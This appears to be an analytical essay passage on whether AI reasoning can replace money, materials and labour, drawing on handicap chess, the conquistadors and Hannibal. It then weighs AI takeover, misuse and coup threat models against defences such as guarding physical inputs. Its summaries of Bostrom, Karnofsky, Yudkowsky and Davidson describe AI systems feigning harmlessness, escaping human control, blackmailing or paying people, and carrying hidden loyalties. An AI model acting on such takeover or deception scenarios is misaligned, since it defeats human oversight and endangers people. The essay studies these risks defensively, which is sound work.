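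Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Someone with a 1% chance of a serious mistake on each move has about a 49% chance of getting through 70 moves without one. If harder positions raise the risk to 3%, the chance falls to 12%. One mistake may not be fatal with a lead that big, but the chance of making a second or third also grows with the number of moves.

Leela's record in casual online games probably exaggerates its strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning move on to something harder while people who lose keep trying, and that many players copy Leela's speed and play too fast. Prize money reduced these problems in Jerusalem. In a comment on the same post, a reader who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess reported beating Leela after several attempts when it played without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces on the board,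 the reader could simply check each of Leela's moves for danger.

### Less orderly contests

Chess has fixed rules, and both players see the whole board, so Leela always has exact information about how far behind it is and where every enemy piece stands. titotal points out that real conflicts also involve secrets, new technology, betrayals and far more possible strategies, and thinks all of these favour the more intelligent side. That seems right for new technology, but secrecy can hurt either side. In a war, a weaker side that misjudges how far behind it is or where enemy forces are may attack when it should have waited.

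Other differences between chess and real contests favour the side with more resources. A rich country that loses an army can often raise another, whereas a chess player can gain new pieces only by getting a pawn to the far end of the board. The players in Jerusalem also had to think alone, but in most real contests a rich side can reduce the gap in skill by hiring advisers or buying machine reasoning of its own.

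Leela also gets as many rematches as its developers want. Kaufman, in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, says the developers trained each network on 100,000 to 500,000 games, mostly against programs that play like people. Losing any of these games did no harm. A rebel army can't practise like that, and it usually has to win several times in a row. In Jerusalem, Leela won 58% of the games it started without a rook. At that rate, its chance of winning five in a row would be about 7%.

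### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a famous case of small forces defeating much larger ones. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon, according to the Macmillan textbook chapter *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he had taken Tenochtitlán, the Aztec capital. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men.

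Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used these cases in a 2020 talk to argue that an AI system could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* describes conquest as largely a matter of diplomacy. A small force wins one fight, gains allies and uses them in the next, so it never has to face everyone at once. A force of 600 that doubled with each victory would pass 30,000 after six victories.

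Cortés's army did grow roughly like that. Kokotajlo puts the share of native allies in it at 98%, and if 600 Spaniards made up the other 2%, the army had 30,000 soldiers. So it's misleading to say that 600 men defeated an empire. Cortés was able to gain most of the soldiers he lacked because the Aztecs already had bitter enemies, above all the city-state of Tlaxcala, which was also using him. One reader replied to Kokotajlo by citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, a history that describes many hostile peoples looking for allies against each other.

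The best evidence for Cortés's cunning comes from a fight with other Spaniards. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest him with a force several times larger than Cortés could bring against it. Both sides had steel and horses, and neither was more immune to disease. Cortés bribed some of Narváez's men with gold, attacked at night, captured Narváez and recruited most of his soldiers. Weeks later the Aztecs drove this larger army out of Tenochtitlán and killed several hundred Spaniards, and Cortés survived because Tlaxcala took him in.

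Smallpox then killed thousands of people in Tenochtitlán. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* attributes the city's fall as much to the epidemic as to military resources and strategy. The epidemic also killed many of Cortés's allies, but few Spaniards. In Peru, an epidemic, probably smallpox, is thought to have killed the previous Inca ruler. His sons fought a civil war over the succession, and the war had just ended when Pizarro arrived.

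Kokotajlo plays down the Spaniards' equipment. Their guns were slow to reload, many of them swapped metal armour for the Aztecs' cloth armour, and plenty died in battle. He still thinks technology was one reason they won. Pizarro's men killed thousands of people and lost none of their own when they captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in an ambush. But most of his attendants were unarmed, so it is weak evidence of how much the Spaniards owed to horses and steel and how much to the plan.

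Pizarro's plan to seize the Inca ruler wasn't original, since Cortés had already seized the Aztec ruler Moctezuma. Kokotajlo suggests that the Spaniards' main advantage over the Incas was their experience of meeting unfamiliar peoples. If so, much of what looks like superior reasoning was information from earlier expeditions, which the Incas had no chance to collect.

Kokotajlo's third case is Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the years after 1506. Disease didn't help him, which suggests that small forces can win without it. Kokotajlo's earlier post, *Cortes, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, says he usually had about a thousand European soldiers. But Afonso had ships with heavy cannon, and most of the places he took could be reached from the sea. He failed to take Aden, which he needed to close the Red Sea to rival traders.

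All three men are famous because they succeeded. Kokotajlo guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and he said this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro. Narváez led one of the failed expeditions. He marched into Florida with about 300 men in 1528, and four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico.

These cases support Kokotajlo's claim that a small force doesn't need overwhelming strength at the start, but they are weaker evidence that cleverness decided the outcomes. Cortés was clearly good at winning people over, but he would probably have died in 1520 if there had been no Tlaxcala to ally with.

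### Hannibal in Italy

Hannibal, the Carthaginian general, also counted on victories to bring him allies. He reached Italy in 218 BC with about 26,000 men. The ancient historian Polybius wrote that Rome and its allies could call on more than 700,000. Hannibal won three great battles in under two years. In the last, at Cannae, he surrounded a much larger Roman army and killed perhaps 50,000 men in a day.

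Some cities in southern Italy then joined Hannibal, including Capua, one of the largest. But most of Rome's allies in central Italy stayed loyal, and he had to spend much of his time protecting his new allies. Carthage sent him few reinforcements, while Rome kept raising new armies.

The Romans also began avoiding most large battles with Hannibal and attacked his allies and supplies instead, much as titotal exchanged pieces to give Stockfish fewer chances to set traps. They retook Capua in 211 BC. Hannibal stayed in Italy for years without losing a major battle, but couldn't win the war.

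In 203 BC Carthage called Hannibal home to defend it against Scipio, a Roman general who had studied his methods. Scipio beat him at Zama the next year, with the help of cavalry under Masinissa, a Numidian king who had fought for Carthage earlier in the war.

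## What this means for AI threat models

Arguments about dangerous AI often depend on an imbalance like the one between Hannibal and Rome, where one side reasons better and the other has more of every other resource. A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause a harm, with which resources and by which steps. AI supplies the reasoning, so a threat model for AI has to explain where the other resources, such as data, money and physical access, come from.

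An AI system acting alone would start without hands, property or legal authority. A person using a chatbot has hands but may lack skill, materials or money. A government already has most of these things, so what matters is how much more it could do with them if reasoning were plentiful.

### An AI system acting alone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the classic account of an AI takeover in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, divides the takeover into four phases. First, researchers build a system that helps to improve itself. The system then comes to do most of the work of improving itself, and its abilities grow explosively. Next, it prepares in secret, pretending to be harmless and escaping human control if necessary. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition.

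Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help such a system: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. Several are ways to get a missing input. But he counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that good at social manipulation could find helpers almost by definition, but this does not establish whether better reasoning would ever produce such an ability.

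The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. Some AI system reasons much better than people, or about as well but faster and in far greater numbers.
2. More power would help it reach its goals, those goals conflict with human interests, and nobody corrects this in time.
3. It can turn reasoning into money, computers and human allies.
4. It can turn those into physical power that no longer depends on human cooperation.
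5. It can do all this before anyone stops it.

The last three premises are about substitution. Philosophers also dispute the second premise, because gathering power takes effort that a system could spend on its actual task. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) replies that extreme resources would serve many open-ended goals better than moderate resources would, but presents this argument as credible rather than established.

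Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) assigns probabilities to a similar list of premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Carlsmith gave a 40% probability to the premise that power-seeking by some AI systems would grow into the disempowerment of all humanity. He put the overall probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%. Changing the 40% to 100% would raise the original 5% estimate to about 13%, and changing it to 4% would lower the estimate to 0.5%.

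Carlsmith worries that mistakes of this kind may grow. He thinks a power-seeking AI system would be more like a virus that escapes from a laboratory, which spreads and becomes harder to contain, than a bridge that collapses, which does limited damage. If so, a system that started with very little could still be dangerous, provided its early gains made later ones easier and people were slow to respond.

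Later versions of the argument explain how reasoning could lead to physical power. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AI systems could first persuade, pay or blackmail people to act for them, and later gain control of machinery and robots. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), in their fictional example a system no cleverer than a "moderately genius human" wins through speed and numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against the chess engine Stockfish, whose winner is predictable even though the moves are not. That is true when both sides start with all their pieces, but in handicap chess a big enough material advantage can reverse the result.

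In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky drops superintelligence from the argument altogether. He imagines a system that can do any job a person could do remotely. Training it takes far more computing power than running it, so the developer could use the training hardware to run a huge number of copies. If training took $10^{30}$ calculations and one copy used $10^{14}$ a second, the number of copies that could run for a year would be

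$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}\times 3.15\times10^{7}}\approx 300\text{ million}$$

Karnofsky estimates several hundred million AI copies, equal in number to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and rent more hardware, but they would still need somewhere to run that people couldn't switch off. He suggests human allies could own such a place for them.

Sceptics of AI takeover have mostly attacked the first premise, that AI could soon become superintelligent. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lists 143 mechanisms proposed in debates about existential risk from AI. Ten speakers argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, while only two argued that physical and infrastructural limits would prevent a fast takeover. Because AI has improved so quickly, the objection about physical limits may turn out to be the better one.

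### Whether intelligence is power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. People's brains have changed little in 20,000 years, but people now have power stations and aircraft. By this reasoning, a more intelligent machine would become powerful only if it also got the tools.

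The computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom on similar grounds. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity let humans dominate other animals. Davis replies that a much larger increase came earlier in evolution and had no such effect. A superintelligent machine might therefore exceed people in intelligence as much as an elephant exceeds a mouse in brain size, and still not dominate them.

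In *The mistake of conflating intelligence*, Dwarkesh Patel adds that power in human societies comes mostly from authority and trust. Presidents are powerful because millions of people accept their orders as legitimate, whereas physicists, however intelligent, don't run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, while Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, which he thinks is more likely than a single AI outwitting everyone.

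An AI system's speed is a big advantage in causing harms that need only computers and a much smaller one elsewhere. Suppose a system thinks 50 times as fast as a person and its owners take a week to notice that something is wrong. In that week, the system can do nearly a year's worth of human thinking, but it gets only a week of deliveries, building work and replies from hired helpers.

Yudkowsky makes much the same point about human help in *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*. He thinks a system connected to the internet would probably begin by getting people to do things, since many would cheerfully volunteer. But because people are "glacially slow", he thinks it would soon have reason to build faster infrastructure of its own. To explain how it might do so, he refers to *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's 1992 analysis of machines built from individual molecules. Nobody has built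 the kind of molecular factory Drexler describes. A very capable system might need fewer experiments than people would to build one, but it's hard to believe it would need none, and the slow human helpers would have to run the first of them.

The number of AI copies is a better reply to Patel, because many copies working together form an organisation. One of his readers points out that a single AI system is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share what the copies learn. But copies running in somebody else's data centre still depend on its owner. Karnofsky also assumes that the copies would coordinate against people. If some of them reported the others, having more copies would help the defenders too.

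Most of Cortés's army came from people who already wanted to fight the Aztecs. An AI system might find similar allies, such as a government that wanted the AI's weapons designs or people who thought that AI systems deserved freedom. Recent attempts by AI agents to run businesses suggest that it would have more trouble paying strangers from its own earnings. People can also change the rules. When the *Superintelligence 8* reading group discussed a program that gained a significant share of the world's wealth by trading, one member said that the world would shut down the stock markets before it would accept this.

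I think the most convincing reply requires very little cunning from AI systems. Karnofsky expects people to do most of the work of making these systems numerous and powerful, because it is profitable. If companies and armies give AI systems control of bank accounts, factories and weapons, premises 3 and 4 hold without the systems having to manipulate anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's position allows for this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. They suggest controls such as giving each system only the access it needs. But external limits work only while people maintain them, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe their view as a prescription as well as a prediction. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much access companies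 and governments will give AI systems, and studying the systems' intelligence can't settle that.

The power needed for an AI takeover also depends on what counts as a takeover. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales distinguishes domination, in which AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent lives, and disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses influence over the future of civilisation. An AI system could dominate some people by controlling one thing they depended on, but AI systems would have to take over decisions across politics, business and war to disenfranchise everybody. Bales concludes that the most radical outcomes require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting these is speculative.

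Extinction requires still more. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in many places and circumstances, so an argument for extinction has to explain why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere. They also describe a slower route to disempowerment, in which people delegate more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. That route requires neither a physical attack nor the missing inputs.

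### A person with few resources

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that AI could give people who want to kill on a large scale the ability to do so. Few people have that motive, and those who do have rarely had the training. Someone with the discipline to finish a doctorate in virology usually has a career to lose. If an AI adviser can replace the doctorate, lack of training is no longer a safeguard.

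Whether AI can replace a doctorate depends on which inputs the person is missing. When the missing input is computer skill, AI can supply nearly all of it, and recent attacks are evidence of this. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones but not new in kind, and the agency thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

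Breach reports from Japan suggest how large the change may be. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about eight times as many per day. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, though the count doesn't measure AI's contribution. One break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports, so the number of attacks may have risen less than the number of reports.

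AI seems to have given the attackers mainly extra labour. Someone who could already break into one badly maintained system could now try thousands, much as people solving old ciphers could try ideas that nobody had had time for. Neither agency's account shows that a complete beginner can now defeat a well-defended organisation.

AI has helped less when the missing input is materials or practice. In the 2025 laboratory trial, where the organisers provided the laboratory, novices with AI did no better overall than novices without it. Someone acting in secret would also have to find equipment and supplies without attracting attention, and couldn't ask people working nearby for help.

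The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists in the early 1990s. Its attempts to use biological weapons caused no known deaths. Its nerve-gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult had hoped. The case shows that money and scientific training don't guarantee success. It is less reassuring about AI, because some of the cult's failures came from mistakes that a good adviser might have caught.

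AI companies make judgements like these in their safety frameworks, which set thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The table compares the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
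|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significantly helps more capable actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to cause far greater harm |
| OpenAI | Gives meaningful help to novices with a basic relevant background, for known threats | Enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process through connected equipment without people |
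| Google DeepMind | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | No second threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI define the lower threshold by the user's skill and don't specify how much money or equipment the user has. Google DeepMind defines it by resources. Whether the threshold covers a wealthy person with no training or a graduate student with no money could therefore depend on the company. OpenAI's higher threshold is unusual because it covers a shortage of labor as well as knowledge, since a model that could run the equipment would not need a skilled user.

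All these thresholds describe what somebody could achieve in practice, whereas a company can most easily test what a model knows. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards with Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the lower threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent that July. These decisions were reasonable, because a proper laboratory trial can take longer than the gap between model releases. But because the safeguards were precautionary, they are not evidence that AI had supplied everything a novice lacked.

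A model reaches OpenAI's main threshold for hacking by removing existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyber operations on a larger scale, and the threshold doesn't mention the user. This matches the British agency's description better than a threshold based on novices would, because the trouble came from more attacks rather than cleverer ones.

### A government or company that uses AI

AI could narrow the gap between weak and powerful actors or widen it, and the elasticity of substitution largely determines which. Take two actors with the same amount of reasoning, one of whom has 100 times as much of everything else. Now give both of them 100 times as much reasoning. With the constant-elasticity formula and equal weights, their outputs change as follows:

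| Elasticity | Poorer actor | Richer actor | Richer actor's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1 to 2 | 2 to 100 | 2 times to 50 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1 to 30 | 30 to 100 | 30 times to 3.3 times |

If reasoning and resources are complements, as most of the evidence on production suggests, a fall in the price of reasoning most helps those who already have factories, soldiers and laboratories. Richer actors can also buy more computing power, which adds to their advantage. Fears about lone terrorists and fears about governments therefore depend on partly opposite assumptions about whether reasoning can replace resources, although both can be right about different tasks.

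*AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, examines the danger that powerful people could use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to seize or keep power illegally has so far needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to administer them, and enough of both have to keep quiet beforehand. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

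AI could remove that check by replacing the people. Davidson and colleagues describe a leader who staffs the army and the civil service with AI systems loyal to one person. They also consider hidden loyalties, which a developer could build into systems that many institutions later adopt. Finally, they worry that a small group might have sole access to the best systems for strategy, hacking and weapons development, giving it an advantage nobody else could match.

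A head of state has authority, money and weapons, all of which a newly escaped AI system would lack. A head of state planning a coup still needs obedient labour, and AI companies hope their products will supply labour. The coup argument therefore seems to me to require less of AI than the takeover argument does.

Seizing a country still requires physical force. AI can replace an analyst or a censor with software, but replacing a soldier at a roadblock takes a robot. Until armies have enough capable robots, soldiers can refuse to fight. Davidson and colleagues expect military automation to weaken this protection over time. Controlling a country also takes more than force, since a government may hold the official buildings but be unable to govern if officials and taxpayers stop cooperating.

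AI could let smaller groups do damage sooner. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a forum post about an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, argues that such models will shrink the coalition needed for "targeted political disruption". A group that can disable something important at the right moment may not need overwhelming force. The post also predicts that similar abilities will spread to other companies and eventually to open models. More groups would then be able to disrupt a government, though hacking abilities wouldn't give them the means to run one.

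Better alignment doesn't solve this problem and could make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* describes the trade-off. An AI system that reliably does what its controllers want is less likely to take over, but more useful to controllers with bad intentions. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to build systems that refuse to help with coups, no matter who gives the order, and want outsiders to check those systems for hidden loyalties.

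### Breaking one link

It is easier to disrupt a country than to run it. Charles Jones offers a general explanation in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, where he argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harms. Improving a process made of complementary steps requires improving nearly all of them, whereas one broken step can stop it. Conversable Economist quotes his example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings turned brittle in the cold, and would have exploded even if everything else about it had been perfect.

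The constant-elasticity formula supports him. In a process with ten equally important inputs and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making one input 100 times as plentiful raises output by 11%, while cutting it to a hundredth lowers output by 91%. If the inputs were good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2, the same increase would more than triple output and the same cut would lower it by only 17%. Complementarity therefore makes sabotage much more effective than improvement.

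The formula leaves out repair, though. In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carried almost half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut the whole pipeline as a precaution, and petrol stations across the south-east ran dry. As Jones's argument predicts, the attackers caused these shortages without touching the pipes. But the company restarted the pipeline after about five days, and the shortages soon ended.

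In the worked example, a 91% fall that lasts a week removes less than 2% of a year's output, while the 11% improvement lasts all year. The damage outweighs a year of the benefit only if it lasts more than about six weeks. Jones's point is strongest for harms that people can't quickly repair, such as deaths, and weaker for the many failures that engineers can fix. Spare capacity also limits the damage, because a second supplier can substitute for one that fails.

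An attack is also limited by the steps that AI doesn't make easier. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step from an initial failure to a catastrophe needs separate evidence. Suppose an attack has four necessary steps, each with an independent 10% chance of success. The whole attack then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If AI makes two of the steps certain, the chance rises to 1 in 100. That hundredfold increase in danger is serious, but the chance can't rise further unless at least one of the other two steps also becomes more likely to succeed.

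The number of attempts may matter more than the chance that each one succeeds. Software can repeat a failed attack on another target within seconds, so even a 1% success rate would produce a steady stream of victims. An attack that takes materials and months of work can be tried far fewer times. Jones mentions the misuse of a superhuman programmer against the financial system or a virology laboratory. The financial system would be open to many quick attempts. The laboratory is worrying because its computer security also protects equipment and materials that most attackers lack.

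### Guarding what reasoning can't replace

If AI makes some steps of an attack easy, it makes sense to defend the steps AI can't help with. In the four-step example, cutting the chance of success at one remaining step from 10% to 1% reduces the attack's overall chance of success from one in 100 to one in 1,000, whatever the AI system can do. In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones observes that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare. Governments put much of their effort into monitoring the material needed to make them.

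Guarding physical inputs has a practical advantage over restricting models. Open models have trailed the best closed ones by only a few months this year, so a company whose model refuses dangerous requests can delay misuse for only a limited time. A guard on a physical input works against users of every model, including models that nobody has built yet. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check each order and the customer's identity, and many already do.

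The other threat models require guarding different inputs. An AI system acting alone needs money, computers and control of machinery, so its owners can limit its permissions and require a person to approve large payments or new hardware. A would-be dictator needs other people's cooperation, so there is value in keeping people in positions where they can refuse an illegal order, even though this may look inefficient once AI can do their jobs.

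The main objection is that a scarce input may not stay scarce. Making DNA to order cost several dollars per genetic letter around 2000 and now costs less than ten cents. Remote laboratories and better robots could make practical skill less scarce too. AI may speed up these changes by finding methods that need less of whatever the authorities are watching. The Manhattan Project's largest uranium plant filled a building half a mile long and used enormous amounts of electricity. Modern centrifuges need about a fiftieth as much electricity for the same work, which makes a plant easier to hide. Centrifuges still require uranium and very good engineering, so governments keep some control but can no longer rely on spotting a huge building.

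Narayanan and Kapoor also object that non-proliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. A rule that keeps an input away from lone attackers leaves it with governments and large companies, the actors in the coup scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand attacks and recover from them. That is clearly right for hacking, where there is no rare material to guard and ordinary maintenance would have stopped most of the recent attacks.

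Resilience to biological threats has bottlenecks too. A vaccine can be designed in days, as Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine was, but trials and manufacturing take months, so governments that want to rely on a quick recovery have to pay for factories, stockpiles and trial networks before an outbreak begins.
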